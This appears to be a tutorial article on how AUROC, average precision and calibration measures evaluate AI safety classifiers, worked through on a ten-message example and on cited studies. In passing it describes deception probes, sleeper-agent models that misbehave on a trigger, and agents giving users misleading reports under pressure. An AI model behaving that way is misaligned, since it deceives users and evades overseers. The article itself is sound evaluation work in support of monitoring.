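# Ranking metrics and calibrated risk: what average precision and AUROC can and cannot show about AI safety classifiers

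## What do ranking metrics and calibration each measure?

A safety classifier is a program that takes in a piece of text, or the internal state of the language model producing it, and returns a number meant to rise with the likelihood of harm. AI developers use guard models, which are language models that label a user's prompt or a system's reply as safe or unsafe. They also use probes, which are much smaller classifiers, often a single linear function, that check a running model's activations for signs of things such as deception or a high-stakes request. Other classifiers monitor software agents while they use tools, or filter documents before a model trains on them.

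Engineers usually call the number a score. Ranking metrics measure whether harmful cases score higher than harmless ones, and they depend only on the order of the scores and the true labels. Calibration is how accurate the scores are when read as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are harmful. Most of the vocabulary comes from medical testing, document search and weather forecasting, and all of it can be worked through by hand on a small example.

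### Ten messages

Suppose a chat service's filter gives each of ten messages a score between 0 and 1, which the service treats as the probability that the message is harmful. A careful reviewer reads all ten and finds four harmful.

| Message | Score | True label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmful |
| B | 0.85 | harmful |
| C | 0.75 | benign |
| D | 0.65 | harmful |
| E | 0.55 | benign |
| F | 0.45 | benign |
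| G | 0.35 | benign |
| H | 0.25 | harmful |
| I | 0.15 | benign |
| J | 0.05 | benign |

The share of harmful cases in a population is its base rate, here 0.4. Real traffic usually has a much lower base rate, but this one keeps the counting short. The filter mistakenly put a benign message, C, near the top and a harmful one, H, near the bottom.

### Scoring the order

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the fraction of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful message scores higher. Four harmful and six benign messages make 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six benign messages, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. D outscores every benign message except C, which adds five, and H outscores only I and J, which adds two. The total is 19, so AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

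Put as a probability, AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. A perfect order gives 1, and a filter with no ability to tell the classes apart gives 0.5. Ties need a rule, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the definition with the usual one, which counts a tie as half a success:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random benign one.

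Average precision (AP) is calculated from the top of the same list. Precision at any point is the share of messages up to that point that are harmful, and AP is the average of the precision at each harmful message. Here, precision is 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B, 3/4 at D and 4/8 at H, so AP is 0.8125. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines AP as the integral of precision over recall, the share of all harmful cases found so far. AP is therefore the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). For a finite list, the average calculated above is the usual estimate of that area, and people use the two names almost interchangeably.

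AUROC counts every misordered pair equally, while AP drops more for errors near the top of the list. Swapping the scores of B and C puts one more pair in the wrong order, which lowers AUROC to 18/24 and AP from 0.81 to 0.73. Swapping H and I instead, far down the list, also lowers AUROC to 18/24, but AP only falls to 0.80.

AP and AUROC also respond differently to the base rate. Suppose each benign message now arrives ten times with the same score, so that 4 of 64 messages are harmful. AUROC stays at 0.79, because each harmful message still outranks the same share of benign messages. But D now has ten copies of C above it, and H has forty benign messages above it, so precision falls to 3/13 at D and 4/44 at H. This lowers AP to 0.58.

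Researchers disagree about whether this makes AP the better metric for rare harms. Many machine-learning papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when one class is scarce. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that as a general rule and add that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subpopulations where positive labels are more common. A review of 32 performance measures by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, agrees. It argues that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two metrics measure different things, not because AUROC overestimates performance. Either way, an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate of its test set.

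### Drawing a line

A filter that blocks messages needs a threshold, a score at or above which it flags a case. The threshold fixes two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags; it is the same thing as recall, and doctors call it sensitivity. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags. Together they make up the operating point. Three possible thresholds for the ten messages look like this:

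| Threshold | Flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A–B | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/6 = 0.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | A–E | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | A–H | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, a common summary of performance at a single threshold. It happens to be the same in all three rows, although one filter misses half the harmful messages and another flags two thirds of the innocent ones. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the top score to the bottom gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve is 19/24, the same fraction found by the pair count.

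People easily mix up the FPR with the share of alarms that are false. At threshold 0.5 the FPR is 0.33, since two of six benign messages trip the filter. The share of false alarms is 0.40, since two of five flags are wrong. That second figure is one minus the precision, and it depends on the base rate π:

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

With π = 0.4, the formula gives the precision of 0.60 in the table. In the traffic with ten copies of each benign message, TPR and FPR do not change, but the filter raises 20 false alarms alongside its 3 true ones, so precision falls to 0.13.

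### Reading the score as a probability

So far the scores could have been any numbers at all, provided they kept their order and the threshold moved with them. Calibration is about their values. Write u for the stated probability. A filter is calibrated if, for every value u that it gives out,

P(harmful | stated probability = u) = u

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition for any two-class classifier and traces the idea back to weather forecasting. Its earliest example is a table from 1920 in which the forecaster Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions (53 per cent) when the forecast was between 40 and 49 per cent, so those forecasts were a little low.

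A single forecast cannot show whether a filter is calibrated. Message H scored 0.25 and turned out to be harmful, but that is not in itself a calibration error, because a quarter of the messages with that score should be harmful. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a calibrated classifier does not have to be right every time. A filter that gave all ten messages a score of 0.40 would match the observed frequency of harmful messages exactly, but it would be useless for telling harmful messages from benign ones. Every harmful-benign pair would be tied, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

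To check calibration in practice, one sorts cases into bands of similar stated probability and compares the average in each band with what happened. For the ten messages, with five bands of equal width:

| Band | Messages | Mean stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | A, B | 0.90 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | C, D | 0.70 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | E, F | 0.50 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.50 |
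| 0.2–0.4 | G, H | 0.30 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.0–0.2 | I, J | 0.10 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.10 |

This is a reliability table. Plotting the fourth column against the third gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated filter's points lie along the diagonal. Two messages per band are far too few to judge a real filter.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps in the table, with each band weighted by its share of the cases. Here every band holds a fifth of the messages, so ECE = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10)/5 = 0.22. The value depends on the choice of bands. Two bands of five messages each would give 0.10.

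*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes two quantities that share the name ECE. The version above groups cases by their score for the positive class, here "harmful". The other groups them by the score of the class the model predicts, and compares that confidence with the share of correct predictions. This second version puts A, at 0.95, and J, at 0.05, in the same band, because the filter is 95 per cent confident that A is harmful and equally confident that J is not. With bands a tenth wide, it gives an ECE of 0.27 for the ten messages. Comparing published ECEs therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

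The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where harmful counts as 1 and benign as 0. Message A contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, while C and H, which the filter badly misjudged, contribute 0.5625 each. The mean over all ten messages is 0.1925. (Brier's original definition sums over both classes and gives twice this value, as Silva Filho and colleagues note, but most people now use the halved form.) Stating the base rate of 0.40 for every message would score 0.24, so the filter does modestly better.

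The flat filter is perfectly calibrated on these messages but has the worse Brier score, because the Brier score also measures something other than calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues show how it splits into calibration loss, which is the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different outcomes. If each score on the ten messages is rounded to the mean of its band, so that A and B both become 0.90, for example, the rounded filter has a Brier score of 0.17. Calibration loss accounts for 0.07 (the average of the squared gaps in the table), and refinement loss accounts for 0.10, all of it from the two bands that hold one harmful and one benign message. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve its best expected value.

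### Order, operating point, probability

The measures above answer to three separate demands that people make of one and the same score.

| Demand | What it asks | Usual measures | On the ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | Do harmful cases score above benign ones? | AUROC, AP | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Right operating point | At the threshold in use, how much harm gets through and how many benign cases trip the filter? | TPR and FPR, precision, F1 | TPR 0.75, FPR 0.33 at threshold 0.5 |
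| Right probability | Do cases given 0.7 prove harmful seven times in ten? | Reliability table, ECE | ECE 0.22 |

The Brier score has no row of its own because it depends on both the order and the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues make much the same distinctions, which they call discrimination, classification and calibration. They observe that a model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse, because a ranking metric depends only on the order of the scores.

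Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 patients it had an AUROC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10 per cent, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.36. It also underestimated the total number of malignancies, which was 23 per cent higher than the sum of its probabilities. Each of these three results needed its own calculation. The last compares totals, which is the crudest test of calibration. By the same test, the chat filter overestimates the total, since its ten scores sum to 5 and the reviewer found 4 harmful messages.

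### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Many AI safety papers confusingly use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold. Suppose the chat service decides that its filter may flag at most one benign message in six. A threshold of 0.6 meets this limit, since the filter then flags A to D and only C is benign. Many of these papers would call this calibrating the filter to a 17 per cent FPR. But the scores haven't changed, and 0.75 is no more a true probability than it was before. "Threshold setting" is a plainer name for this. Recalibration instead means using labelled cases to fit a function that converts scores into probabilities.

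Recent papers use "calibration" in both senses. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports how many deceptive agents a probe catches at a threshold "calibrated to 2% FPR". Gao lists calibration among the eight things that a claim about a monitor must specify, and defines it as the population and the rule used to lock the threshold. But McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, are referring to probabilities when they mention "imperfect probe calibration". They wanted to pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model, and because they did not trust 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, they picked the cases closest to the median score.

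### Where the numbers appear

Papers on guard models mostly report AUPRC and F1. For example, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which uses a language model to assess which label, safe or unsafe, better explains a text. Its main metrics are AUPRC, for ranking, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Lek and colleagues use that threshold for every model and dataset because, they argue, developers often do not know the proportion of harmful cases, which they would need to tune it. On a scale of 0 to 100, LLaDA-Guard averages an AUPRC of 92.66 and an F1 of 84.91 over six benchmarks. The largest Qwen3Guard model has a higher AUPRC (94.06) but a lower F1 (82.75), so the two metrics put the guards in opposite order. The paper also reports ECE and the Brier score, but in a separate comparison. Other guard papers lead with F1 alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for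 example, reports an average F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks for its smaller model, along with a precision of 91.8 and a recall of 90.5.

AUROC is usually the main metric reported for probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses it as the primary metric and reports 0.999 for a probe on the smallest Gemma 3 model it tested. Papers increasingly report an operating point as well, usually the TPR at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues chose their best probe by its mean AUROC, which was above 0.95 on their development data, and then reported that it catches 43 per cent of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1 per cent. They had balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. In principle, this balancing does not change AUROC, TPR or FPR, but it would inflate any precision computed from the same data.

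Zhang and colleagues provide the fullest current example for a probe. They had AI agents carry out everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure, used a language model to judge whether each agent's report to the user was misleading, and tested a probe for outright false claims on 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs. Its AUROC is 0.979. It catches 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at an FPR of 1 per cent, 21 at 2 per cent, and all 37 at 5 per cent. However, the TPR is measured over whole runs and the FPR over single turns, and a run has many turns in which a false alarm can occur.

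## Can a high average precision or AUROC show that the risk estimates are right?

No, AUROC and AP use the scores only to put cases in order. Replacing all of a filter's stated probabilities with other numbers changes neither metric if the order stays the same. The chat filter would still have an AUROC of 0.79 and an AP of 0.81 if it kept the ten messages in the same order but put the chance of harm below 1 per cent for all of them, or above 99 per cent for all of them.

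### Why the values drop out

A function g is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. If such a function is applied to every score, then g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, and g(sᵢ) = g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ = sⱼ. AUROC depends only on these comparisons between harmful and benign cases, so g cannot change it. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof for a system that predicts whether a language model's reasoning will end in a correct answer.

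AP needs one more line. The precision at a harmful message i is

(harmful messages scoring at least sᵢ) / (all messages scoring at least sᵢ)

Both counts come from comparing scores with sᵢ, so g leaves them alone too, and AP is the average of these fractions.

*When, Not How Much* (2026) makes the argument for both metrics, with two practical conditions. First, different scores must stay different after the computer rounds them. If a function squeezes high scores towards 1, the computer may round two of them to the same number. Second, the same function must apply to every case in the ranking. If a service rescales the scores of its English and French messages differently and then pools them, the pooled order can change.

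Dividing by ten and cubing are both strictly increasing for scores between 0 and 1. Here is what they do to the ten messages, four of which are harmful:

| Stated probability | AUROC | AP | Flagged at 0.5 | Sum of the ten probabilities | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.79 | 0.81 | A–E | 5.0 | 0.22 |
| s/10 | 0.79 | 0.81 | none | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| s³ | 0.79 | 0.81 | A, B | 2.5 | 0.24 |

All three filters rank message A as the most likely to be harmful, but they give it different probabilities of being harmful: 95, 9.5 and 86 per cent. Depending on the filter, the expected number of harmful messages is either 5 or 0.5.

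Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) ran a similar test on real data by raising a classifier's probabilities to 25 different powers. The AUROC, averaged over classes, did not change. The Brier score was best near a power of 1, which leaves the probabilities as they were.

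Adjusting the scores with a function that has flat stretches can change AUROC, because it creates ties. Replacing each of the ten scores with the mean of its band ties C with D and G with H, which raises AUROC from 19/24 to 20/24. So a small change in AUROC after someone adjusts the probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything.

### A perfect ranker and a flat forecast

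Suppose a filter gives every harmful message a probability of 0.51 and every benign one 0.49. It ranks all the harmful messages above all the benign ones, so AUROC and AP are both 1. But its probabilities are poorly calibrated. All the messages given 0.51 are harmful and none of those given 0.49 are, so every stated probability is 0.49 away from the observed frequency.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use this example, with scores of 0.5 plus or minus a small ε, in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* to argue that calibration and discrimination are separate properties. The example supports their argument, but their description of such a model as "maximally miscalibrated" is wrong in general. The average gap here is 0.5 − ε at any base rate, and a perfect ranker can have a larger gap if its scores are all near 0 or all near 1. If 90 per cent of cases are harmful, a filter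 that gives them 0.02 and gives the benign ones 0.01 has an average gap of 0.88. If only 1 per cent are harmful, scores of 0.99 for harmful cases and 0.98 for benign ones give an average gap of 0.97. For a perfect ranker, the limit is the larger of π and 1 − π, where π is the base rate, and this is 0.5 only when the classes are balanced. If the ranking need not be perfect, the gap can reach 1, since a filter could give 0 to every harmful case and 1 to every benign one.

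An ordinary ECE calculation might miss the problem. With five bands of equal width, 0.49 and 0.51 fall in the same band. On the ten messages, the mean stated probability in that band is 0.498 and the observed frequency is 0.40, so the ECE is only 0.10. With equal numbers of harmful and benign messages, it would be zero.

The flat filter from the ten-message example is at the other extreme. It gives every message a risk estimate of 0.40 and is calibrated, even though its AUROC is 0.5. Its AP is 0.40 because the AP of a constant score equals the base rate when tied cases enter the calculation together, as *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) notes.

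### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both properties, and some algebra separates them. Take all the cases with the same stated probability u, and let o be the share of them that are harmful. The mean squared difference between u and the outcomes in this group is

(u − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the error in the stated probability. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the filter had stated o. Now average over all cases. By the law of total variance, the average variance within groups is the overall variance, π(1 − π), minus the variance between groups. This gives

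Brier score = mean of (u − o)² − mean of (o − π)² + π(1 − π)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives them in the same two steps. Reliability is the calibration loss from the ten-message example, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is high when the filter sorts cases into groups with very different rates of harm. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution.

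For the filter with scores rounded to band means, the observed frequencies in the five bands are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Resolution is 0.14 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.07 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.17, as before.

Ranking quality is related to resolution. If someone gives each group a new stated probability, different from all the others, each group still contains the same messages, so only reliability changes and resolution stays the same. But resolution does not measure whether the groups are in the right order. Reversing the rounded filter's ranking would leave its resolution at 0.14 but lower its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.17.

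The ten original scores are all different, so each message forms its own group, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and resolution is at its maximum of 0.24 however the scores rank the messages. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends a decomposition that avoids this problem by choosing the groups from the data. Starting from the lowest score, it merges neighbouring cases wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises. For the ten messages, this gives frequencies of 0 for I and J, ¼ for E to H, ½ for C and D, and 1 for A and B.

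These merged frequencies have a Brier score of 0.125. Miscalibration is the amount by which the filter's own Brier score exceeds this, and discrimination is the amount by which the merged frequencies improve on the flat forecast. They take the places of reliability and resolution:

| Filter | AUROC | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.79 | 0.068 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
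| s/10 | 0.79 | 0.224 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.349 |
| s³ | 0.79 | 0.063 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| 0.51 if harmful, 0.49 if benign | 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.40 for every message | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The first three filters differ only in miscalibration. Cubing the scores slightly improves the Brier score but slightly worsens the ECE, so even two measures that respond to the probabilities can give opposite results. The perfect ranker's miscalibration cancels everything it gains from discrimination, leaving its Brier score at 0.2401, marginally worse than the 0.2400 of the filter that ranks nothing.

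Ten messages are too few for the exact values to be reliable, and merging always makes results from a small sample look better than they should, because it fits the groups to the same labels used to evaluate them. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) applies this decomposition to signals read from language models and treats it as descriptive for that reason. It also compares the terms only within a dataset, because the uncertainty term changes with the class proportions.

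Real forecasts can also discriminate about equally well but differ in calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared several institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin had nearly equal discrimination scores, 0.053 and 0.052, but their miscalibration scores were 0.014 and 0.034. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast discriminated much less well than Dublin's, with a score of 0.035, but had a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) because its miscalibration was only 0.007.

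A better ranking can still make a model more useful, but people can lose that advantage by reading its scores as probabilities. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, compared a naive Bayes model (AUROC 0.791, Brier score 0.328) with a decision tree (AUROC 0.671, Brier score 0.231). They averaged each model's loss from errors over a range of relative weights for misses and false alarms. When they read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold from the weights, the tree had the lower average loss, at 0.231 against 0.328. When they used the weights to decide what share of cases to flag, and took that share from the top of the ranking, the naive Bayes model had the lower average loss, at 0.188 against 0.248.

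Two perfectly calibrated filters with the same AUROC can still be useful for different decisions. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and two calibrated filters score them. The first gives a tenth of cases 0.95 and the rest 0.45, and the second gives a tenth of cases 0.05 and the rest 0.55. Both have an AUROC of 0.59 and a resolution of 0.0225. But a service that blocks anything above 0.8 can use only the first filter, and a service that waives review for anything below 0.2 can use only the second. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to judge probabilities, makes the general point that judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

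### What average precision has in its favour

There is a better case for using AP than AUROC to assess absolute risk, because AP is calculated from precision, and precision at a given threshold is an observed frequency. When the chat filter flags everything scoring at least 0.5, three of the five items it flags are harmful, whether or not 0.5 is meaningful as a probability.

Precision at several thresholds gives a rough check of calibration. Two of those five messages scored above 0.8, and both were harmful. The other three scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and one of them was harmful. The filter's average estimate for these three was 0.65, about twice the rate of harm that the reviewer found. Someone could rebuild the whole reliability table from a full precision-recall curve with the threshold and number of flagged cases at each point.

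AP averages precision over the whole curve, so it doesn't show the precision at any particular threshold. The chat filter has an AP of 0.81, but there is no threshold at which 81 per cent of its flags are harmful. Filters with nearly the same AP can also behave very differently in use. Suppose a second filter ranks a harmful message first, a benign one second, and the other three harmful ones third to fifth. Its AP is 0.80. To catch all four harmful messages, the second filter has to flag five messages, including one benign one, while the first has to flag eight, including four benign ones. If the service can review only two messages, the first filter is better because its top two are both harmful, while only one of the second filter's top two is.

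A further difficulty is that precision belongs to the population in the test. The formula given earlier is easier to see through when written with odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

odds of harm among flagged cases = (TPR/FPR) × odds of harm among all cases

If a filter has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 18. On a balanced benchmark, where the odds start at 1 to 1, this gives a precision of 0.95. In traffic where 1 per cent of messages are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same filter at the same operating point has a precision of 0.15. Among 10,000 such messages, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision is below 0.02.

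The whole precision-recall curve depends on the base rate in the same way. A threshold low enough to flag every case has a precision equal to the base rate, so the curve always ends at that value, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) observes. The AP expected by chance also changes with the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calculates that a random order has an expected AP of 0.512 on a balanced set of 200 cases, and of 0.011 on a set of 10,000 with a base rate of 1 per cent. An AP of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on the first set, but indicates a very informative ranking on the second.

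Anyone who has the TPR and FPR at a threshold can correct for this. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends calculating precision at the application's base rate and plotting it over a range of base rates, so the test set doesn't need to match the real proportions. The calculation assumes that harmful and benign cases in use resemble those in the test. A published AP alone isn't enough for this calculation, because it doesn't give the TPR and FPR at any particular threshold.

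### Why exchanging AUROC for AUPRC does not help

Developers who distrust AUROC when harm is rare often report AUPRC instead. McDermott and colleagues prove exactly how the two differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen harmful case, and let E stand for the average over such cases. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

On the ten messages, the FPR at the scores of A, B, D and H is 0, 0, 1/6 and 4/6. These average 5/24, so AUROC is 19/24. The calculation for AP divides each FPR by the share of messages that the filter would flag at that score, including the message itself because the sample is so small. That share is 4/10 at D and 8/10 at H. The four results average 0.3125. Multiplying this by the benign share of 0.6 gives 0.1875, so AP is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125.

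Because of that division, false positives weigh more at strict thresholds, where the filter flags few cases, so AP reacts most to errors near the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues prove this for single mistakes, in which a benign case is ranked immediately above a harmful one. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AP more when the mistake is higher in the list. Swapping C and D raises AP from 0.81 to 0.88, while swapping G and H raises it only to 0.83.

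They therefore prefer AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, for instance when picking a few molecules for expensive drug trials. They prefer AUROC when misses are the greater danger, because the harmful cases a system would miss are low in the ranking, where AUPRC gives mistakes the least weight. The choice is harder for a safety filter whose misses are dangerous but which can flag only a tiny share of traffic, because mistakes far down the ranking don't affect what it catches.

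McDermott and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing models by AUPRC. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent, and repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric. Corrections chosen by AUPRC mostly benefited the group with the higher base rate, while those chosen by AUROC benefited the groups about equally. In a more realistic version, they picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores at each step, and choosing by AUPRC made the ranking worse within the group with the lower base rate. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar. If the same effect holds for safety filters, choosing them by AUPRC could favour topics or languages in which harm is common over those in which it is rare.

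The paper's results concern which ordering mistakes matter most. FPR(t) and P(score > t) are both shares of cases that score above a given case, so dividing every score by ten leaves them, and therefore average precision and AUROC, unchanged. The paper does assume calibration in its theorem about groups, which requires the model to be perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate. McDermott and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to recalibrating a model that developers have optimised for either metric.

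## Which safety decisions need a probability, and which need only an order?

A ranking is enough when someone has already settled how many cases to act on and every harmful case is equally bad. If the number of cases is itself part of the decision, or if harms differ in size, the values of the scores usually start to matter. Common safety decisions sort roughly like this:

| Decision | What it needs |
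|---|---|
| Read the 500 most suspicious logs | Order, near the 500th place |
| Flag at most 1 per cent of benign messages | Operating point |
| Block a message when letting it through would cost more on average | Probability, near the threshold that the costs imply |
| Compare risks across categories or systems | Probabilities on a common scale |
| Add up expected harm | Probabilities that are right on average |
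| Release a system only below a stated risk | The rate of harm in actual use |

### Reading the 500 most suspicious logs

Suppose a company has 100,000 logs of its AI agents' work and enough staff to read 500 of them. It should read the 500 with the highest scores, and dividing every score by ten wouldn't change which logs those are. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) trace the popularity of ranking metrics partly to document search, where a page holds a fixed number of results however good they are.

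Even here, AUROC and AP are only rough guides. McDermott and colleagues showed that AP gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. But this company's staff read only the top 500 logs, so swapping the 10th and 20th makes no difference, and neither does swapping the 5,000th and 6,000th. Only mistakes that push a harmful log below 500th place matter, and the share of harmful logs among the 500 measures those directly.

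The order is also not enough if some harms are much worse than others. Suppose one log has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster with a harm of 100, and another has a 50 per cent chance of a nuisance with a harm of 1. The expected harms are 2 and 0.5, so the possible disaster should come first. If the classifier reported the cubes of these probabilities, the ranking by probability would stay the same, but the calculated expected harms would be 0.0008 and 0.125, and the nuisance would come first.

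The company also can't tell from the order whether reading 500 logs is enough. Suppose 200 of the 500 turn out to be harmful. The 99,500 unread logs might contain 10 more harmful ones or 1,000 more, and the list would look the same either way. To estimate how many remain, the company must either add up calibrated probabilities for the unread logs or read a random sample of them. It could also use the probabilities to decide when to stop. If reading a log costs $10 and catching a harmful one saves $2,000, the next log is worth reading as long as its chance of being harmful is above 0.5 per cent.

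### Staying within a false-alarm budget

A service that can tolerate flagging 1 per cent of its benign messages can set its threshold from benign messages alone, at the score that only 1 per cent of them reach. These scores don't have to be probabilities. The service then needs to know the TPR at that threshold, which can't be determined from AUROC alone.

Suppose one filter ranks 90 per cent of harmful messages above every benign one and scatters the rest at random among the benign messages. A second filter ranks every harmful message above 95 per cent of benign ones but below the remaining 5 per cent. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the first filter catches about 90 per cent of harmful messages and the second catches none, but at an FPR of 5 per cent the second catches all of them.

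*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about classifiers that detect misaligned AI. It was prompted by an Anthropic blog post about probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Most of those probes had AUROCs of about 99 per cent, which left little room to compare them. The post's author, who works on privacy, borrows an example from research on attacks that extract personal data. An attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand, and guesses at random for everyone else, is dangerous. An attack that is slightly better than chance for everyone is not, even if the two have the same AUROC. (It would be about 0.5005.)

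The analogy with privacy is imperfect, because exposing one person may be enough for an attack to succeed, while a monitor that catches one harmful case in a thousand is nearly useless. The author grants this and relies on a narrower similarity, that rare events matter a lot in both. That seems sufficient to support the practical advice to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes so that the low-FPR end is visible. A reply to the post agreed that the field needed better standard metrics for rare but consequential events, and included the new plot and a table of TPRs for Anthropic's probes.

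Later results support this worry. The deception probe that Zhang and colleagues tested had a high AUROC but missed most deceptive runs at an FPR of 1 per cent. However, a table of TPRs at fixed FPRs can't reveal wrong probabilities either, because, like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

### When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm

A false-alarm budget limits one kind of error without putting a price on the other. If a service can price both, it can work out the best threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a benign message, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that the message is harmful. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, flagging the message costs (1 − p)·C_FP and letting it through costs p·C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

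p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent is right only if the two errors are equally bad, which is a strange assumption for most safety filters.

Now suppose 10,000 messages fall into three groups. One filter states the true chance of harm for each group, and another understates it tenfold:

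| True chance of harm | Understated chance | Messages | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 9 | 8,991 |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the accurate filter flags the first two groups. It raises 905 false alarms and misses 9 harmful messages. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 99, the weighted total is 905 + 9 × 99 = 1,796. The understating filter flags only the first group. It raises 50 false alarms but misses 54 harmful messages, for a total of 5,396. That is three times as high, although both filters rank the messages identically and have an AUROC of 0.93.

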